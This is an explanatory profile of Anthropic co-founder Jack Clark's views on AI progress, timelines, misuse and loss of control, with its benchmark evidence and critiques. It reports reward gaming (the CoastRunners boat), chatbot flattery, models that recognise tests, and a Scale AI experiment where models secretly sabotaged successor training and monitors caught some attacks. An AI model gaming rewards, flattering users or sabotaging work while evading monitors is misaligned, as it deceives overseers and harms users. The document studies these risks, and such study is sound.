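# Jack Clark's views on AI risk, timelines and powerful AI

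## Who Jack Clark is and how his views formed, 2016 to 2024

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. He was a journalist before he worked in AI. According to Roush (2016), *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*, he earned a degree in English literature from the University of East Anglia and spent 19 months at the technology news site The Register, covering data systems and cloud networks. He joined Bloomberg News in August 2014, where he first covered companies such as Oracle and Dell, and later Google and AI. In August 2016 he left to become strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old. He later became its policy director.

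In December 2020 Clark, the researcher Dario Amodei and five colleagues quit OpenAI to found Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on a Chinese news site, Clark explained that if he had stayed, he would have spent half his time arguing and half working. He did not insist that his side had been right, and thought it might take another ten years to find out. He ran public policy at Anthropic for more than five years, The Verge reported. He became head of public benefit on 11 March 2026 (date from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). In that post he leads the Anthropic Institute, formed from the company's teams for stress-testing models, studying their effects on society and tracking their effects on the economy.

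Clark started Import AI in 2016, and more than 100,000 people now read it each week, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. A typical issue summarises several papers or events, adds his opinion under the words "Why this matters", and closes with a short piece of science fiction. The newsletter is the best source for what he thought in a given year, because he wrote each issue before he knew how things would turn out, and because much of his other writing from these years has co-authors. But he has written nearly all of it while working for a leading AI company, and since 2021 he has also had a founder's stake in one.

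### The charts

On a Bloomberg podcast in June 2026, Clark described what set his course (The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* is an edited transcript). For two years at Bloomberg he printed out research papers and plotted their results over time, including how well programs recognised images and played Atari games. Such results mostly come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In vision, sound, video and games, he saw the start of what looked like an exponential curve, and he concluded that a single general-purpose technology lay behind all of them.

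In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) points to two results that relied on computing power. In 2012 a team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network that used more data and computation than earlier entries. A few years later AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the best human Go player after practising on a scale no person could match. Clark also noticed that the papers he read all seemed to use Nvidia's chips. He pitched a story about this, but Bloomberg never ran it.

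Clark gave these recollections after his bet on AI had succeeded, so they should be discounted somewhat. There is less evidence from the time, but it agrees with them. Joe Weisenthal, who hosts the podcast, read out a message that Clark had sent him on 2 August 2016: "AI is more important than anything else". Two weeks later, Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving* (2016) quoted him calling AI "tremendously important". Barr (2025) recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that Clark's editor thought the move was a terrible idea and told him so. Clark was sure of AI's importance, but nothing he wrote that August gives a date for any development.

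There is also a decent objection to the charts, in a report Clark co-wrote. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) showed the best score on ImageNet rising from about 70 percent to 98 percent in five years, passing the human score of 95 percent. But it also pointed out that researchers often pick popular tasks because they are tractable, so fast progress on them is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of robotics had hardly advanced. Work on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computation used to train it, eventually gave the inference stronger support. By early 2023 Clark was writing in the newsletter that these laws had made AI development more predictable and reliable, though they break down with very little or very much data.

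### The boat that never finished

Clark made his first well-known statement about what could go wrong with AI four months after he joined OpenAI. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI post dated 21 December 2016, he and Amodei described an accident with a video game. OpenAI's researchers were using reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

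The game was CoastRunners, a boat race. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race, included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, and trained an agent to maximize the score. The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing its movements to hit each one just as it reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race.

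Nothing had malfunctioned. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) later explained that designers add points along the way to make a goal easier to learn, but these points can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the points for a move equal the change in some quantity that depends only on the boat's position, such as how far along the course it is. Under that scheme, a boat that circles back to where it began earns zero for the lap. CoastRunners gave points each time the boat hit a target, so each lap added to the total.

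The wider problem, called alignment, is making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Clark and Amodei wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers fall back on proxies that are easy to measure. They were confident in this diagnosis but much less confident about solutions. An agent might learn by imitating people, from people's ratings of its behaviour, or by training on many games until it picked up the common sense that the aim of a race is to finish. They doubted the last of these, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might apply that lesson where leaving the road is disastrous.

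The boat race is only one example, so it is weak evidence. The failure was obvious and did little harm, and the researchers could switch the agent off, so it was not a case of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The score was also badly chosen, and rewarding progress along the course would have fixed the problem. That kind of fix is less convincing for a goal such as "be helpful", which nobody knows how to measure directly. Clark was still using the boat to explain the faults of chatbots in a speech in October 2025.

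### Misuse, and an argument about costs

The 2018 report dealt with misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, listed in order of contribution, with Clark third. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out unemployment, accidents like the boat's, and the risk that competing developers would cut corners on safety, though they called these threats real and urgent.

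"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mainly argued that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people. In phishing, for example, a fraudster can send one crude message to millions of people, nearly all of whom ignore it. Or he can research a single victim and write something that a friend might have sent, which works far better but takes skilled labour. A program that does the research and the writing would let him send tailored messages to many people. The paper therefore predicted more attackers, more attacks per attacker, and attacks on targets that had not previously been worth the trouble. It also predicted that attackers would become harder to identify, and that AI would make possible some attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice or swarms of drones too numerous to steer by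 hand.

Clark and his co-authors were sure that malicious use would grow as AI spread, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks. They thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and they admitted to many disagreements among themselves. They also did not settle how openly researchers should publish, but they suggested looking into risk assessments before publication and "central access", where customers use a system through its owner's service without holding a copy. They warned that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition.

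The voice forecast came true almost exactly on time. In early 2023 Clark reported in Import AI 317 that the start-up ElevenLabs had offered a free tool that could clone a voice from about a minute of audio, that anonymous users had made malicious recordings with it, and that the company had put it behind a paywall. The general claim that misuse would rise along with use is less impressive, since it is hard to imagine it turning out false.

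### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI tried some of this on its own language model, GPT-2. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It was weak by later standards. On familiar subjects it produced reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Clark and six colleagues worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a version about 8 percent as large.

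Clark and his co-authors called withholding the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew other labs could rebuild the model, but they hoped to gain time for a discussion. They also asked governments to start measuring AI's capabilities and effects, a request that later became the core of Clark's policy work.

By May OpenAI was calling the experiment staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and outside researchers studied the larger versions before publication. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples beforehand, so the figure better reflects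 what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 than what GPT-2 could do alone. Detection looked difficult, because OpenAI estimated that a working detector would have to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. More than five groups had already replicated the model.

When OpenAI released the full model, it also reported that a research centre at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already in circulation, and this small difference was one reason for the release. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, but said that it could not be aware of every threat.

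That finding cannot settle whether the caution was justified. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the model too weak to be worth abusing, and the public had only the smaller versions for all nine months. MIT Technology Review reported other criticisms that August in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 and so helped to show how little protection secrecy gave, argued that withholding the model mainly slowed research on countermeasures, because the best tool for spotting its text was the model itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to be much use, but saw some value in the precedent.

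Clark himself defended the release as a precedent. He told the magazine that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create those examples where none existed. The release did fairly well as a precedent. According to 凤凰网, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic now often open a new model to some users first and widen access after testing.

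### Power behind an interface

As models became more capable after OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, Clark began to worry about more than individual criminals. The programmer Simon Willison has collected several of his remarks from this time. In October 2022 Clark expected that everyone would soon generate text, video and music to their own taste, and that people would lose some of their shared sense of reality. He called the implications "vast and unknowable". The next month he predicted endless political battles over which biases a model should display.

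Clark helped to hold a model back in 2019, but he later sounded frustrated with companies that built astonishing things and found them too risky to release. In a passage about a Google system that generates music, which Willison quoted on 5 February 2023, he wrote that the future had arrived and was "locked up in a datacenter" with small groups who knew their own power and were afraid to use it, though he did not say what they should do instead.

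GPT-4, a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time), came out a few weeks later. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that it had a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that even its makers had not yet found. It was much stronger than its predecessor, accepted images, and could take in far longer texts, so nobody had tried more than a small part of what it might do. He concluded that the uses people saw in March 2023 were the comparatively dumb ones, and that the full range of possible harms was also unknown.

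An item in his newsletter a few weeks earlier illustrates this. Facebook researchers had trained language models of the same sizes as the GPT-2 family to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, which worked for models with about 775 million parameters or more. In 2019 OpenAI's partners had examined models of that size for misuse in fake news and propaganda. The comparison is imperfect because the Facebook team trained the models further, but it shows why tests before release can miss a lot. Scaling laws do not help much either, because they can predict how well a model will score but not what people will find to do with it.

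Clark was more interested in the politics of GPT-4. He compared it to an oil refinery at the dawn of the oil age, because one private company controlled the model and sold restricted access to it through an interface. He and his co-authors had suggested this kind of central access in 2018 as a protection against misuse. Five years later he described it as hard political power, and he found it perplexing that governments stood by. He expected a backlash, and thought the historical precedents were either messy revolutions or an overreaction by the state. Anthropic was building the same kind of model, so his criticism applied to his own employer as much as to OpenAI.

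Keeping a model in a company's datacenter also did not reliably stop others from copying its abilities. In the same issue, Clark described Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model for about $600. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89. Clark observed that criminals would not care that OpenAI's terms of service forbade using its outputs to build commercial rivals. He did not resolve the tension between his worry that companies held too much power and his worry that their models would leak out to everyone.

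Clark has said that he repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (March 2025), he called himself a technological pessimist who had become an optimist "through repeated beatings over the head of scale". His pessimism was about how far the technology would get, not whether it would do harm. As an example, he said that Anthropic had predicted in internal documents in 2024 that Claude would soon be writing most of the company's code, yet he and his colleagues were still surprised when this began to happen roughly on schedule.

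## How soon he expects powerful AI, and why

In March 2025 Politico asked Clark for an underrated big idea, and he chose the speed of AI progress. He said that powerful AI systems, with intellectual capabilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners, would arrive "in late 2026, or early 2027". Simon Willison, who quoted the answer on his blog, wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he takes Clark more seriously than many others because of Clark's newsletter.

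Anthropic made the same forecast as Clark. Anthropic (2025) sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan on 6 March. Its public summary of them gave the same dates and attributed the dates to an essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive. The summary also defined powerful AI by four abilities, so readers can check each part of the forecast separately.

One is intellect at the level of Nobel winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has reached that level in mathematics. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The evidence for biology and engineering is thinner,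 and "most disciplines" is a demanding standard.

Powerful AI should also be able to use everything a person uses at a computer, from text and video to the mouse and the browser. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable proxy for this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the model still fails on most projects.

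Powerful AI would also be able to work alone for "hours, days, or even weeks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to this with its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the horizon would reach a forty-hour week about two months later, still inside Clark's window.

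AI has made the least progress on the last ability, controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. Clark said in October 2026 that AI systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely, but he gave no measurements. That month he also covered a test of visual common sense, with questions such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 percent, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. As of early December 2026, no public model has all four abilities. The forecast has a few months left, and it looks likely to come true in some fields but fall short of the definition as written.

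### The case for 60 percent

By 2026 Clark was forecasting a narrower event, the automation of AI R&D with no human involved, so that a frontier model could train its own successor. In *Automating AI Research*, issue 455 of the newsletter, published on 4 May, he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a person could say "Make a better version of yourself" to such a system and it would do it. He often calls this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, though strictly that term means the loop that would follow, in which each system builds a better one. He did not expect automated AI R&D in 2026 and, if pushed, gave 30 percent for 2027, though he thought somebody might demonstrate it on a weaker model within a year or two.

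Clark's argument starts from what AI researchers do day to day. Every few years a new idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They also run many variations on old experiments. Clark regards most of this work as engineering, and he thinks AI can already do a vast share of it, perhaps all. If so, AI systems with few original ideas could still improve themselves, though more slowly than creative systems could.

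Most of the essay is evidence that AI is automating the engineering, and nearly all of it is public. These are the main series that Clark reports:

| Test | What the AI must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real faults in software projects | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (by May 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a paper's code and reproduce its results | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
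| MLE-Bench | Build systems for 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training test | Speed up code that trains a small model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code in the last test four times faster. Clark also cited METR's time horizons, which had risen from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. He passed on the view of Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, that 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. METR's November figure of 27 hours is well short of that, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

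PostTrainBench is the most informative of the tests he cites because it is the one where AI does worse than humans. AI agents must raise the scores of small open models by training them further. The human standard is the finished versions of such models, made by professional researchers at AI companies. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the human versions.

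Clark asked readers to assume that he knew the flaws of each benchmark and to look at the overall trend. This is a fair defence against flaws that differ from test to test, since they should roughly cancel out, but not against a flaw that the tests share. Most of these tests share the flaw that a computer can check the answer. Clark acknowledged that this makes one kind of task, writing the low-level code that runs AI on chips, unusually suitable for automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro in June 2026, explains in a footnote that the size of the 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up.

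Clark treated creativity as the open question, and did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas. His examples from mathematics were modest. In one, a team tried a Google model on about 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, of which it considered one interesting. He also counted AlphaGo against his own case. The program played a famous and startling move, known as Move 37, in 2016, and he thought no AI had produced a comparably impressive flash of insight in the ten years since. He gave this lack of creativity as his reason for not expecting automated AI R&D in 2027.

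### Working the odds

Clark ruled out 2026, so his numbers imply a 30 percent chance that AI R&D is automated in 2027, a 30 percent chance that it happens in 2028, and a 40 percent chance that it happens later or never. If it doesn't happen in 2027, the chance for 2028 becomes 0.30/0.70, or about 43 percent. So he expected the yearly odds to rise, as one would if AI were gradually becoming creative. But as of May 2026 he considered the two years equally likely, except that in one place he put a plus sign after the combined figure of 60 percent.

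The remaining 40 percent received less attention than it deserved. Clark wrote that if AI R&D were not automated by the end of 2028, it would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in the current way of building AI. This seems too strong. A shortage of chips or electricity could delay automation without any such deficiency, as Favaro and Clark pointed out a month later. A deliberate slowdown of the kind Clark has since called for could do the same.

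Axios called the research agenda that Clark's institute published that week partly "a positioning play", because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible company at the frontier. That possible motive is a reason to check his evidence, most of which is public.

### Research taste and the move to 2027

In October 2026, Clark wrote in Import AI 476 that he now thought full RSI was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, reversing his earlier view. He gave no new percentage, but if he still put the chance at 60 percent or more by the end of 2028, his figure for 2027 must have risen above 30 percent. His reasons were a series of mathematical results that looked creative and a new benchmark of research taste.

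*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test meant to measure how well a model plans research, separately from how well it writes code. It splits the work between two AI agents. The "Researcher", which is the model under test, receives a problem, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model, and describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always the same Anthropic model, writes and runs the program and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single powerful chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts also took the Researcher's role, working with the same Coder, with at least two experts on each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

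They scored taste as a "compute multiplier". If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a result and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

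Clark reported these results accurately but left out several that point the other way. Models now reach the expert's result much sooner, but when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and measured only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration. That measure had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks also had quick, clean scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

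The finding on originality matters most for Clark's argument. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by how new their ideas were, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Taken alone, this counts against the view that AI is becoming creative, but the human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of those, 72 percent combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified a known part. TasteVal therefore gives decent support to Clark's older claim, that a lot of AI research needs no invention, and very little to his newer one, that the missing creativity has begun to appear.

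TasteVal also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on, and the other evidence on this is less favourable to him. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short in both the papers they cited and the ideas they stated. This is a harsh way to score originality, since a brilliant proposal nobody else had thought of would count as a miss.

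Favaro and Clark had some evidence from inside Anthropic. They took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone on a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. However, the human had chosen badly at these moments, and on 127 others where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

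The mathematics is the better reason for the revision, and it has become stronger since Clark wrote. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, when the previous record for a year was four. Counterexamples, which one might expect a machine to find by brute search, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones. This makes it hard to say that AI lacks creativity altogether. The results don't show whether the ability carries over to AI research, where there is no proof to check.

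### The singularity claim

Clark assumes it does carry over. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he published the text in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He uses "the singularity" to mean a period when science and technology move so fast that people struggle to keep up, an idea he took from the writer Vernor Vinge. He told the audience that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had started. He spent most of the lecture on how countries could share the benefits, with a scenario for economic growth and a call for restraint.

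He first cited AI's contributions to problems such as Navier–Stokes and the Jacobian conjecture, where AI had often supplied the core insights. In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI were in trials. He was impressed that a single model could do most of these things. He also noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, had risen from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of problems from professional mathematicians, the best score had risen from 2 percent in November 2024 to 94 percent.

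His favourite example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, in percent. When the physicists looked into its apparent mistakes, the model maintained that the official answers were wrong, and in several cases the physicists found errors in their own calculations. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Clark takes success in frontier science as a sign of creativity, and expects a creative system to be good at AI research too.

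Clark defines the singularity by the pace of science, but most of this evidence measures what AI can do in a test. A model can score 98 percent in physics without speeding up physics research. Mathematics is the exception, because djbinder's count does measure pace, and the word "singularity" fits there. Clark remarked that people were already spending their time trying to decode what AI had found. The word does not yet fit medicine, since Clark conceded in the same lecture that a large number of new drugs is of little use if people can test only a handful.

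In a lecture at Oxford on 21 May 2026 he had already put dates on some of these expectations. According to BitsMinds' *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark*, a short item on a small news site, he predicted that:

- AI would help to make a Nobel-grade discovery within 12 months, by May 2027
- companies run by AI would make millions of dollars within 18 months, by November 2027
- two-legged robots would assist tradespeople within two years, by May 2028
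- AI would design its own successors by the end of 2028

None of these predictions has reached its deadline. The Nobel prediction will be hard to judge even in May, because committees often wait years before honouring a discovery. The prediction about companies should be the easiest to check, provided that someone defines how much human help is allowed.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

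If Clark is right, AI companies should already be getting faster at making AI. Favaro and Clark reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged by May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Favaro and Clark believed that the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstated the gain, because lines of code measure quantity and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

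Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. The lab attributed the unusually good score of one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

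Both reports can be true. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Favaro and Clark described this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it. Progress may also be getting harder, so that a laboratory needs more research just to keep its old pace. DeepMind's evidence is more relevant because DeepMind measured the finished models, while Anthropic mostly measured the work that went into development.

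DeepMind's position then became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which falls far short of automated AI R&D. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index, though he may have been describing models that came after the October report.

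Measurements from outside the companies show faster progress. METR's time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double in about half that time. But this does not show that AI's help with research caused the speedup. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures and linked its timing to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It added that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

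Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan pressed this last point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. This is the most serious objection to Clark's forecast, because it explains how his benchmarks could all rise and still be misleading. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against the objection, since people judge the freelance work and scores have risen sharply there too. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

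A company that has automated most of its research may still be a long way from the loop Clark has in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research and found that progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. When a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress could sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. At DeepMind in October, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

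## What he fears: loss of control, misuse and economic upheaval

When Clark published his IMF lecture, he told readers that he would write more about the risks of AI in coming issues of *Import AI*. Five issues later, he had not done so. *Import AI 482* covers Huawei's chips, drone detection and a new start-up, and the issues in between have only scattered items on danger. His fullest account of what frightens him is a speech from a year earlier, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which he gave in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California.

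### Systems that nobody fully understands

In the speech, Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are just clothes on a chair. He said that people who look closely at AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature", and that many of them would rather have the light off again.

The argument behind this fairy tale starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers set up the initial conditions, and a system grows that is more complex than anything they could have designed. They find out what it can do by testing it, so they can know that it works without knowing why.

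Clark then claimed that smarter systems develop more complicated goals, and behave strangely when those goals don't fit people's wishes and the situation. He has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he will go to work in Antarctica or sell everything and leave the state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a chatbot might have told him he was absolutely right. Clark sees this as the same fault the racing boat had. In the same issue, he reported that researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had studied 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. The study is good evidence that chatbots flatter users, but it doesn't show that goals get more complicated as models improve, for which Clark offered only his own experience.

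He also worried about situational awareness, a model's apparent recognition that it is an AI system or that someone is testing it. Signs of it had increased sharply in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Clark compared this to a hammer coming off a factory line and saying it is a hammer. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards, which makes tests less reliable as developers' main source of evidence about what they have built.

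AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools and code that companies use to build the next systems. Clark did not think any system yet cared what its successor would be like. But he expected that more self-aware systems would eventually think about their own design, independently of people, and he could not rule out that they would want a say in it.

Clark calls these machines "creatures", but in the discussion after the speech he said that whether they are conscious was "not load-bearing at all". He is scared because something is happening inside a model that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether it is playing the part of a person or has some real self-awareness. He is right that his argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system that deceives its makers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

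Clark also called himself an optimist about alignment, though he added that success wasn't certain. He gave little reason for this beyond the number of people now working seriously on the problem. In April of that year, he had joked about how calmly companies discuss it. Writing about a DeepMind paper, he imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people, and calling this "a long-term research challenge" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

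### Errors that compound

Clark, in *Import AI 455*, his essay of May 2026 on automated AI research, added some arithmetic. Suppose that each AI system trains its successor, and that the method for keeping the successor aligned works 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that it has worked every time is 0.999 multiplied by itself once per generation:

- after 50 generations, 0.999^50 ≈ 95.1 percent
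- after 500 generations, 0.999^500 ≈ 60.6 percent (Clark printed 60.5)

He concluded that things can go wrong quickly unless the method is "100% accurate" and there are theoretical reasons to expect it to stay accurate as systems get smarter. But the formula applies only if each generation carries the same independent risk and nobody repairs a line of systems that has gone wrong.

Repair makes a large difference. If people have a 10 percent chance in each generation of noticing and correcting misalignment, the chance that the current system is aligned never falls below 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 99 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of repair keeps it above 90 percent.

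Dropping the assumption that each generation fails independently can raise or lower the odds of success. If the only danger is a hidden flaw in the method, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that the flaw exists, the odds of success stay at 99.9 percent no matter how many generations follow. But the method might instead get worse as the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. If the failure rate starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every ten generations, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure drops to about 73 percent. Clark's other worries in the essay make this second case more plausible. He pointed out that a system can learn from badly built training tasks that cheating is rewarded, and that it might produce test scores that hide its real aims, which would undermine the checks people need to find and fix problems.

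The calculation is alarming only if AI research becomes extremely fast, which Clark thinks might happen. At one generation a month, 50 generations would take about four years and 500 would take more than forty.

In issue 481, Clark described some evidence on how well people could catch such faults. Scale AI gave frontier models an ordinary job in training a successor, with a secret instruction to sabotage it. The models succeeded in 48 percent of 374 attempts. AI monitors, set to wrongly flag 2 percent of honest work, caught between 56 and 81 percent of the successful attacks. When the sabotage consisted of deliberately poor work, each monitor caught only one case in nine.

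The experiment measured what models can do when told to, not how often they would try it unprompted. The catch rates are much higher than the 10 percent in the example above, which suggests that Clark's simple formula is too pessimistic. However, a monitor that misses one kind of sabotage in this generation will probably miss it in the next, so repeated checks help less than the arithmetic implies.

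### A "non-zero" chance

In a lecture in Oxford on 20 May 2026 (HAI Lab, *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not*, 2026), Clark said that the chance of AI killing all of humanity was still "non-zero" in some plausible scenarios, and that people should say openly that this danger remains, NDTV reported. In the lightly edited text he published in *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark makes the same point without the words "non-zero", and adds that anyone who thinks the technology is without risk is guilty of "hubris or insanity".

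Clark has put percentages on automated AI R&D, but in his Oxford lecture he gave none for extinction. He called the risk "non-zero", which could mean one chance in a million or one in two, so it is hard to tell how far his view is from that of people who think disaster is likely. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, a commentary on the lecture, contrasted him with MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI. Clark and MIRI both expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how likely it is to go disastrously wrong, and so about whether to build it.

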